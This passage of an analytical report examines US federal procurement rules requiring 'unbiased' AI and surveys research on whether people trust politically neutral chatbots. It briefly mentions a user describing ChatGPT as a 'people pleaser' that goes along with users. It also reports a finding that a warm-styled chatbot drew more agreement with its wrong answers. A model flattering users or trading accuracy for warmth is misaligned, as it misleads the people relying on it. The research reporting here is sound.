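- a model, system or data card, which is a document that typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

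An agency can ask for more if it needs to, particularly when the public will use the model. It might request the system prompt, a list of what the content filters block, or the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), where practicable.

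If a vendor breaches the terms and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract, and under the executive order the vendor pays for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must also amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and must do so before extending them. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

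The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the federal guidance does not prohibit any particular model. It requires agencies to demand information, some of which many developers already publish. The firm still called the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer and its terms can affect how companies build their products.

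### The case for the rule and the case against it

The administration argues that a government has a duty not to buy tools that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, adds that ideological bias can "erode public trust in AI systems". Its two examples are a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, and another whose answer was that a user should not misgender somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

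The argument about duty is persuasive within limits. An agency should not explain benefits to the public with a chatbot that favours a party, and a buyer may set specifications. The argument about trust has much less support. The examples show that models have given absurd answers, but the fact sheet has no evidence on how many people trusted AI less afterwards, or whether the new rule would restore their trust. OpenAI's post two and a half months later also lacked such evidence.

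Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supports the goal of OMB memorandum M-26-04 but thinks the memorandum will not achieve it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects mainly that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. Companies choose the benchmarks, can train their models to do well on them, and benefit from the results. An earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI required independent evaluation, which M-26-04 doesn't mention. Vendors can also satisfy the request for a model card with generic answers, because M-26-04 sets no minimum level of detail.

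She has two further complaints about enforcement. The words "to the extent practicable" could exempt the most important contracts, since the main developers had already signed theirs. And users' reports of biased answers go to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them. The second complaint is a little too broad, because M-26-04 also tells agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations, though it gives the public no equivalent.

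Hickok's main example of weak enforcement is Grok, xAI's chatbot. Her group and others warned OMB that Grok had promoted the idea of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated talking points of Holocaust deniers. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department system open to more than three million people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign of them by late March 2026. If officials punish only the slants they dislike, vendors learn to please officials rather than to be neutral.

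### How far the government has applied it

The memorandum has been in force since its release, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as expiring on 11 December 2027. It has changed contracts more slowly and to a lesser extent than its text suggests. The clearest record of this comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use.

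An early draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a standard clause for AI contracts, copied both principles almost word for word and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. It also let the government run its own benchmarks on a model at any time, without having to disclose the questions. A revised draft in June still required contractors to develop and monitor models in line with the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

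Contractors objected to the GSA's AI clause in more than 75 comments, complaining about vague definitions and about having to answer for models they did not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, wrote that contractors in some roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". It was referring to firms that supply or run other companies' models, so this is not an admission by developers. The statement still contrasts with confident public claims of neutrality, and suggests that companies are more careful when a promise comes with a penalty.

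GSA conceded much of this in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause dropped the ban on building in partisan judgments and most references to the principles. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause therefore keeps most of the order's truth-seeking requirement but little of its neutrality requirement.

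The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and feared that officials could use it to exclude vendors. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was happier with the changes, which she thought reflected how unworkable the original requirement was, "both technically and contractually". The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

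The Pentagon, by contrast, told its buyers on 20 October, seven months after the March deadline, that compliance was mandatory, and gave them templates for writing the principles into contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Its components can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A vendor selling the same model to two departments may therefore face a neutrality requirement in one contract and hardly any in the other.

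### Do the promises answer the government or the users?

Companies may promise neutrality to satisfy the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within four months of the order, and M-26-04, issued in December, invited agencies to ask for that kind of document.

Anthropic's best reply is that, by its own account, it has trained Claude for even-handed traits since early 2024, about a year and a half before the order and while Joe Biden was president. Fortune corrected an earlier version of Roytburg's article that got the timeline and the impetus wrong. OpenAI can similarly point to a February 2023 post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, in which it wrote that it instructed raters in its guidelines not to favour any political group.

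If Anthropic's date is right, the order cannot have caused the training to begin. That rules out the simplest suspicion, that the company took up neutrality only after the government asked for it. But Anthropic supplied the date itself, while under attack from the White House. Roytburg found partial support in a company post about elections from February 2024, which mentions testing for "misinformation and bias". The post shows an early concern with bias, but testing a model for bias is different from training it to have even-handed traits.

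Anthropic could already have been under political pressure when it began, even at that date. Conservatives started complaining about ChatGPT's politics soon after its release in late 2022. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after an outcry over the historical images that the order later cited. Developers could see well before July 2025 that a reputation for liberal bias was bad for business.

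It also does not explain what the company did later. A firm can train for a trait for its own reasons and then publicise the results because an official has called the firm woke. The timing suggests that government pressure affected at least the publicity, but it is much weaker evidence that the pressure affected the training.

Federal revenue was probably not the main incentive. Hickok reports that OpenAI's contract cost the government $1 and that xAI charged 42 cents per agency for 18 months. The companies may have hoped for larger contracts later, but they also had to consider regulation and their reputations. A promise of neutrality did not guarantee good relations with the government. Early in 2026, the government had what Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, call a "very public breakup" with Anthropic over the limits that the company placed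 on military use of Claude.

How companies behave when the pressure eases is a better test of their motives. OpenAI kept objectivity as a strong default when it revised its Model Spec in late October 2026, a month after GSA had removed most of the neutrality language from its clause. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI wants neutrality for its own reasons, because the executive order still stands and the Pentagon had just tightened its rules. The memorandum is due to expire in December 2027. If OMB lets it lapse and developers keep training for neutrality and publishing their results, that could be stronger evidence.

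## Do people see chatbots as objective?

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they trust AI, but rarely whether they see chatbots as leaning left or right. The most direct evidence on perceived slant therefore comes from an experiment and some interviews.

### Do people think chatbots are biased?

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans recruited online in December 2025 and January 2026 whether ChatGPT was politically biased. The five possible answers ranged from "a strong left-wing bias" through "relatively neutral" to "a strong right-wing bias". The study mainly tested how warnings of bias affect people, but about a quarter of participants got no warning. In that group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their own party. Most people in the group had no strong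 opinion about its politics.

The difference between the parties fits years of conservative complaints about "woke AI". But participants answered only after ChatGPT had tried for three rounds of conversation to talk them out of a belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. People may think a chatbot is less fair just after arguing with it than after asking it for a recipe. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) also reports that people from both parties saw a left-wing slant in the actual chatbot answers that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed them.

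A national YouGov poll (2026) came close to this question when it asked 1,099 adult citizens, between 31 March and 2 April 2026, how much they trusted AI to "make unbiased decisions". 32% said a great deal or a fair amount, and 56% said not much or not at all. The question mentioned neither politics nor chatbots, so the answers may not show whether people see chatbots as politically neutral. Some respondents may have been thinking of software that screens job applicants, where the usual worry is discrimination by race or sex.

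In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news at least somewhat closely. CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization* reports that some worried about bias in chatbots, while others thought chatbots were less biased than other sources. Neither group knew much about how chatbots work. Many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators with little bias.

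Most of these people had a low opinion of the news media, apart from the outlets they used themselves. They complained of bias, sensationalism and commercial motives. Yet they forgave chatbots for wrong answers, and nobody said inaccurate or outdated information would make them stop using one. In a separate Northwestern University study, described in Columbia Journalism Review, all 20 interviewees preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher, and participants described AI as less biased.

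Everyone in both groups already used AI. Anyone who had given up on chatbots because they seemed slanted would not have qualified for CNTI's interviews, so these studies probably overstate trust in chatbots. They still give some support to developers' argument, because they suggest that perceived bias is one reason people are put off the news. A chatbot with a reputation for bias might lose users in the same way.

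### Trust in companies, in AI and in political answers

Polls about AI companies are weak evidence of whether people trust chatbots on politics, because a person can distrust OpenAI but like ChatGPT, and still ignore the chatbot's answers about a Senate race.

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults how confident they were in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About six in ten had little or no confidence. In 2024, that share was 60% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats, but it is now 12 points higher among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Axios (2026) reported a similar change in its annual corporate reputation poll with Harris. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026.

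Chatbots' answers are probably not the cause. As Axios notes, the White House changed hands in between, and confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI shifted in the same direction. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Executives' political ties may matter too. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers, which they connect to political donations by AI companies and their executives. A developer could lose trust over such ties even if its chatbot were perfectly neutral.

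How much people trust AI generally depends on the task. In a February 2026 poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI and 58% did not trust it much or at all. When YouGov asked about particular tasks a few weeks later, 47% trusted AI to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. The share who trusted it to make unbiased decisions fell between the two.

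AP-NORC asked 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 how confident they were that information from "AI, chatbots, or search results" is reliable and factual, and 49% were not very or not at all confident. The question groups sources that people may trust to different degrees, so someone who trusts Google's search results but not ChatGPT has no good way to answer. About two-thirds had that little confidence in 2024, according to an Associated Press story carried by TribLive. If the questions were worded alike, distrust of this kind of information fell even as Americans grew more pessimistic about AI in general.

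Polls about chatbots' political answers mostly ask whether the answers are accurate. In May 2026, caucusai and the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about political candidates. Candidates led AI tools by 36% to 14%, another 14% considered the two equally accurate, and the remaining 36% said neither was accurate. Among independents, 56% said neither was. Candidates are a natural source on their own positions, which may partly explain their lead over AI tools.

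Earlier polls also found doubts about accuracy. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* reported in March 2024 that about four in ten Americans did not trust election information from ChatGPT. Even among people who get news from chatbots, only 24% told Pew in 2025 that they found it easy to tell what was true there. None of these questions separates political slant from factual error. Voters who think ChatGPT invents facts and voters who think it favours Democrats would both rate its accuracy low, but evidence of neutrality would reassure only the second group.

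The differences between the parties are also surprising:

| Question | Poll | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| Trust AI to provide accurate information | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 47% | 50% | 47% |
| Trust AI to make unbiased decisions | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 32% | 37% | 35% |
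| Trust AI to make ethical decisions | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 23% | 27% | 24% |
| Very unlikely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates (registered voters) | caucusai, May 2026 | 58% | 54% | 60% |

Republicans are at least as favourable to AI as Democrats in every row, although YouGov's gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell DiGiuseppe and Robison that ChatGPT was biased against their side. If trust depended mainly on perceived neutrality, Republicans should trust AI less than Democrats do.

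This is only weak evidence against the trust argument. The polls used different samples and mostly asked about AI rather than chatbots. Something else, such as optimism about the technology, may also outweigh Republicans' view of AI's politics, and they might trust AI even more if they thought it neutral. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect it to be good for society.

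### The machine heuristic

People who know little about chatbots may still see them as fair because they are machines. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a mental shortcut he called the machine heuristic. When people believe a machine did a job instead of a person, they assume the result is objective and free of ideological bias. CNTI's Indian interviewees, who spoke of "neutral aggregators", may have been using this shortcut.

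Some experiments support the idea. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their tasks included forecasting how popular songs would be, which has little to do with politics. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman studied a more political setting in *The Str(AI)ght Scoop* (2021). They reported that presenting an AI as the journalist can weaken the hostile media effect, making partisans less likely to see a story as biased against their side.

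Other experiments found the reverse. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *"Or they could just not use it?"*, Toff and Simon found that Americans trusted news articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even though they did not rate those articles as less accurate or less fair. The drop in trust was concentrated among people who already had more trust in news.

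That last result suggests that the heuristic works by comparison. A machine may look impartial to someone who thinks reporters are biased, as many of CNTI's interviewees did, but not to someone who is happy with a newspaper.

Polls also suggest that few Americans apply the heuristic to everything. In YouGov's July poll of 1,110 adult citizens, 44% thought AI was better than humans at answering factual questions and 18% thought it was worse. But in the spring poll, only 10% thought AI was better than professionals at judging court cases, and 57% thought it was worse. Impartiality is a large part of a judge's job, so if many people believed machines were impartial, more than 10% should have thought AI was better, even though people also want other things from a judge.

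The heuristic casts doubt on the premise that people will see a chatbot as objective only if it behaves neutrally. People who assume that machines are impartial will consider a chatbot objective before they have read any of its answers, whether or not it is slanted. But developers can't count on that assumption lasting once politicians start telling their supporters that the chatbot is against them.

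### Using chatbots without trusting them

Many people have used AI without trusting it. In YouGov's February poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% distrusted it, so at least 21% had used it and distrusted it. If trying AI once counts as use, this refutes the claim that people use only what they trust. The claim could still hold for regular use, because the 23% who used AI regularly could all have been among the 35% who trusted it.

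People clearly don't need strong trust in chatbots to use them, even frequently. Pew found that 24% of adults use chatbots daily, while only 9% of respondents in AP-NORC's poll had high confidence in information from AI. The two polls had different samples, but even if all of the confident people were daily users, most daily users would still lack that confidence. They could have moderate confidence, since about four in ten AP-NORC respondents were neither very confident nor clearly distrustful. The polls are therefore consistent with a weaker premise, that people need some minimum of trust before they make a chatbot a habit.

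The same pattern appears outside the United States. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study of trust in AI. Two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. This survey, too, asked about AI in general, not about political answers.

Low trust in chatbots is less striking when compared with trust in other sources of political information. AP-NORC found that only 13% of Americans have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about elections and politics. About half say each party's campaign messages are rarely or never based on facts.

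Jim Duggan, a conservative businessman in Alabama, used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails, but told the Associated Press in 2024 that he would never trust a chatbot on the presidential election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said in ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. His willingness to rely on ChatGPT seems to depend on the topic.

Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, used ChatGPT to help him choose between candidates even though he doubted its independence. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that he spent hours going through his midterm ballot with the chatbot, although he considers it "just kind of a people pleaser" that goes along with whatever the user leans towards.

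Trust does seem to change how much people check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Their existing attitudes, including how much they already trusted chatbots, mattered more to whether they checked than the properties of the answer.

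If political answers work the same way, users who lose some trust in a chatbot may keep using it but check its answers more. Checking would take time, and users might reject some correct answers, but they could still learn. The experiment also shows that a developer can increase reliance on a chatbot without improving its answers. Participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it had a warm conversational style.

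Developers can fairly reply that people can distrust AI in general and still trust a particular answer. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind, only 29% named chatbots. Others thought of robots, science fiction, or AI-generated images and videos. A person who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI may be thinking of fake videos, and may still accept ChatGPT's explanation of a ballot measure without question.

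People interviewed by CNTI tended to take links to sources as a sign that an answer was accurate, and they rarely clicked on them. They trusted an answer more if they trusted the source it linked to, whether or not the answer reflected that source faithfully. They usually checked an answer only when the stakes were high or it contradicted their assumptions. Users could therefore trust a slanted answer that matches their assumptions and links to a respected newspaper more than a balanced answer that does neither.

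If the trust that matters is trust in a particular answer, polls showing widespread distrust of AI are not evidence that people want more neutral chatbots. Developers would have to show that people trust a political answer more when it seems impartial, which polls about AI in general don't measure.

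## Does seeming neutral raise trust, and does seeming biased lower it?

Experiments can test what the polls leave open, because researchers can vary how neutral a chatbot seems and see what people do. Some researchers have told a model to give more balanced answers, while others have kept the chatbot the same and told some people that it was biased. So far, balanced answers have raised approval slightly, mostly among people whose side the usual answers neglect. Warning people of bias has had a larger effect, reducing ChatGPT's influence by more than a quarter.

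### Do more neutral answers earn more trust?

In May 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a study of how Americans see the politics of language models. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics, such as birthright citizenship and school vouchers, and had 10,007 Americans judge the answers.

For each judgment, a person read two models' answers to the same question, without the models' names, and assessed their partisan slant. People made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each. Comparing answers is useful because most readers can tell which of two answers on the death penalty leans further left, even though nobody can say exactly where the neutral point lies.

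Readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, they saw a left-wing slant in almost every model's answer. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The hostile media effect can't explain the Democrats' judgments, since it would lead them to see a slant to the right.

Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. These models date from early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports a later run on the major models released by late summer of that year. In that run, Grok came out furthest left, and Gemini was the only model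 without a noticeable slant.

These results concern only perceived slant. When OpenAI responded to the study, the three political scientists replied that they were assessing how users see the models' default answers, not the companies' motives, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. On the death penalty, the original answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba had favored abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model's answer under the neutral instruction included strong arguments for both sides and mentioned that the states remain divided. Answers given under this instruction used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. Readers saw less slant in them, and the change was largest among Republicans.

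Accounts disagree on whether this raised trust. Harrison's article, on Stanford's website, reports that users were more likely to trust the neutral answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) mentions higher "reported user satisfaction". The paper's abstract makes neither claim. It reports only that Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models in future, although another version of the abstract reports this increase as an average for all users. Since the paper is the better guide to its own results, the study is evidence that neutral answers make some people slightly more interested in using a chatbot, but not that they increase trust.

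It is also unclear what those Republicans liked. The instruction changed both the tone and the content of the answers, and readers may like a phrase such as "careful consideration" whether or not the arguments are balanced.

Hall draws a stronger conclusion, that Americans of all parties prefer unslanted answers. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when people had judged them unslanted. But this is a correlation, and people may call an answer unslanted because they like it.

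In a newer experiment, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people about trust directly. They showed 7,434 Americans answers to questions taken from Reddit on 20 contested issues. Each participant rated four answers, each on a different issue, without knowing which model had written them. Some were a model's default answers. Others came from GPT-5.4, which was told either to argue for one side or to give each side a short paragraph of equal length and end without choosing between them.

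Participants rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale. Stray and colleagues converted the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so each step equals 0.25.

| Answer | Average approval, conservative side of the issue | Average approval, liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
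| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

GPT's balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than its default answers among people on the conservative side, about a third of a step, and 0.03 lower among people on the liberal side. Balance helped mainly with the people who had liked the default answers least. This fits the earlier finding about Republicans and suggests that a developer who balances a left-leaning chatbot's answers can expect a gain among conservatives and a small loss among liberals.

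Grok's default answers did about equally well with liberals and conservatives, yet conservatives approved of them no more than they approved of GPT's default answers, which leaned left. This suggests that a lack of overall lean isn't enough to raise approval. Part of the reason may be that Grok's lean varied widely by issue. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and conservatives preferred its answers on deportation, so it could still seem partisan on any one issue.

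Two further statements were about the AI rather than the answer: that the participant could trust it, and that they would ask it questions in future. People agreed with these less readily, but the pattern was the same, and balanced answers still averaged above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues conclude that answers both sides approve of are also trusted by both.

The study defines a politically neutral answer as the one that gets the highest equal approval from opposing sides, so finding that people like neutral answers risks being circular. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because its balanced answers were balanced by their layout. A more serious weakness is that participants rated trust right after rating the same answer for fairness, bias and approval. Someone who has just called an answer fair will probably not then say they distrust its author. Trust in an unnamed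 AI after reading 150 words also may not carry over to ChatGPT, which people have heard a great deal about.

Balanced answers also annoyed a few people. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". But participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones.

### What does a warning of bias do?

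DiGiuseppe and Robison used the same chatbot throughout and varied what participants were told about it. They looked for people who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six points, for example by believing that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant rated their agreement with one such misconception from 0 to 4, then had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1), which was instructed to be persuasive but truthful in trying to change their mind.

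Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- **No information.** A waiting screen with no message about bias.
- **Undirected bias.** A message that developers try to reduce bias but that no system is perfectly neutral, and that users should treat the answers as helpful tools, not the last word on contested issues.
- **Light warning.** A message that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's views, so its answers might too. Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one.
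- **Strong warning.** A similar message, plus facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points among people who got no information and 0.86 points among those who got the strong warning. The strong warning therefore reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The light warning reduced it by 23% (9% to 35%). Because the two results are so close, the claim about training data probably caused most of the reduction, with the information about Altman's donations adding little.

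The warning also made complete changes of mind rarer. Without any information, 34.4% of participants either gave up the misconception entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the warning's effect between Republicans and Democrats, or between strong and weak partisans. It was also not clear that people who had trusted AI beforehand were unaffected. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so a developer could train a perfectly neutral model and still lose influence because of a few sentences from a critic.

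Compared with no information, the undirected message made no detectable difference to the final level of agreement (0.017 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.13). The strong warning's effect was 0.22 SD. The undirected message resembles what developers often write, a promise to try for balance with an admission that they may fall short. It may have had no effect because the promise and the admission cancelled out. Still, the result suggests that people can hear that a chatbot is imperfect without discounting what it tells them, whereas hearing that it is biased against their own side does lead them to discount it.

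### Suspicious users argued back

A suspicious user might stop paying attention or might argue. To find out which had happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the more argumentative user in each pair. In a separate run, the model picked the more dismissive user. Each transcript was in about 30 comparisons for each trait.

People who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued more, and they showed little sign of dismissing ChatGPT or losing interest. This complicates the claim that people can learn from a chatbot only if they trust it. Challenging an argument is a reasonable way to learn, and someone who cares mainly about users' independence might welcome it. But here the extra resistance left more people with a belief that most economists reject. The same suspicion would have protected them if ChatGPT had been arguing for something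 false.

These results don't fit a literal reading of OpenAI's claim that learning "only works" with trust. Participants who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party still moved 0.86 points, 72% as far as those who had read nothing. The true share may be lower, because DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who agreed with a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that explains part of the change in every group, the warning reduced ChatGPT's own effect by more than 28%. Either way, the experiment supports the weaker claim that suspicion makes learning from a chatbot harder.

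Stated trust moved much less than belief. The strong warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD, people's willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions by 0.20 SD, and their rating of how persuasive it had been by 0.31 SD. A company that tracked only general trust would have missed most of these effects.

OpenAI's argument depends on political distrust spreading to other subjects, but the warning caused only a small drop in general trust. The trust question was whether chatbots like ChatGPT give reliable information "on topics you care about", which for many people would include health or cooking. Suspicion of ChatGPT's politics therefore seems to have stayed mostly with politics and economics. However, participants received only one warning before one conversation, and hearing the same accusation from a trusted politician for years could have a larger effect.

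### Relying on a chatbot with a visible slant

Suspected bias does not always reduce a chatbot's influence by a quarter. In two fact-checking experiments, openly partisan chatbots lost little influence with people on the other side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports both experiments, which used a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot built from GPT-5.1. The left-leaning one drew on outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, and each was instructed to reflect its side's principles. Participants were not told that the chatbots were liberal or conservative, but they saw the lists of outlets, and most identified the slant correctly.

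In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four of the headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated them again. Trust in a true headline rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly confirmed it, and trust in a false one fell by 0.78 when a chatbot correctly rejected it. A chatbot from the participant's own side raised trust in true headlines slightly more than one from the other side, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible. They found no evidence that trust in false headlines depended on how far the chatbot's politics seemed from the participant's own.

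The exception was true news that favoured the other side, where trust rose less when people saw the chatbot as politically distant from them than when they placed it somewhere in the middle. This is modest support for the developers in the case where neutrality would be most useful, since people rarely need much persuading to accept facts that suit them. But it is only a correlation with how people saw the chatbot, and it didn't recur in a second experiment, in which 293 people chose their own chatbot. Most chose one from their own side, which left few distant pairings to compare.

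Participants also followed the chatbots' incorrect verdicts. When a chatbot labelled a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct confirmation raised it. Such reliance would be dangerous with a less accurate chatbot. These two were right about at least 80% of the headlines, partly because they were instructed to cite a fact-checking site wherever possible.

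A visible slant mattered little here, while a short warning mattered a lot to DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants. One likely reason for the difference is that people checking headlines could see the sources. A conservative who distrusts *The Guardian* may still accept its report that a vote took place, especially if Reuters confirms it. Headlines are also usually new to the reader, whereas the misconceptions were beliefs that participants had chosen and rated a few minutes earlier. And nobody told the people checking headlines that the chatbot was biased against them. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most.

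A much smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Some talked to a chatbot that offered an argument on each side, and others to one that disagreed with whatever they said. Students trusted the contrary chatbot significantly less than the balanced one, but 59% of those who talked to the contrary chatbot changed their position, compared with 31% of those who talked to the balanced one.

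So the chatbot that people trusted less changed more minds. The groups had fewer than 30 people, so the exact percentages mean little. The trust score also included statements about whether the chatbot's advice seemed objective, and a chatbot that argues only one side will score lower on those. Still, the result shows that a chatbot can be more persuasive without being more trusted. The contrary chatbot disagreed openly and gave its reasons, and nobody had suggested that it had a hidden political motive. People seem able to learn from a chatbot that openly disagrees with them, perhaps more easily than from one that is supposed to be neutral but that they suspect of favoring the other side.

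### Losing trust and gaining it

The warning experiment doesn't show that neutrality creates trust, even if suspected bias reduces a chatbot's influence. Similarly, a patient who hears that a surgeon has a grudge against him will refuse the operation, but he needs more than the absence of a grudge to let someone operate.

Most people in the comparison group, who got no warning, had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so a promise of neutrality would have had little suspicion to remove. Neutrality has more room to help among people who already think a chatbot is against them. In the experiments that made answers more balanced, the gains came mainly from Republicans and from people on the conservative side of an issue. On this evidence, neutrality can win back some of the people whom a slant has put off, but it does little for everyone else.

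Another limit is that every directed warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment described a bias against the participant's party. The experiment therefore can't show whether people value neutrality, and would also discount a chatbot they believed to be on their own side, or only dislike opponents. DiGiuseppe and Robison leave both possibilities open, writing of perceived neutrality "or perceived partisan alignment" as a source of influence. An exploratory result in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because people trusted AI more after a chatbot from their own party had agreed with them than after one had disagreed.

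People may also trust a neutral tool for reasons other than its neutrality. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports a test of an AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election cycle. The guide drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American politics, and people who used it rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. But the comparison group used their preferred sources of election information, so the guide differed from the alternative in its data and format as well as its politics. People may have trusted it because it was fair, because it had the right candidates for their district, or both.

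To test the developers' argument properly, researchers would need to give people equally accurate versions of one chatbot that differed only in slant, including one slanted towards the user's views, and follow those people for months. They would also need to record what people did with the answers, because a general question about trust captured so little of the warnings' effect.

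## Do users trust neutrality, or agreement with themselves?

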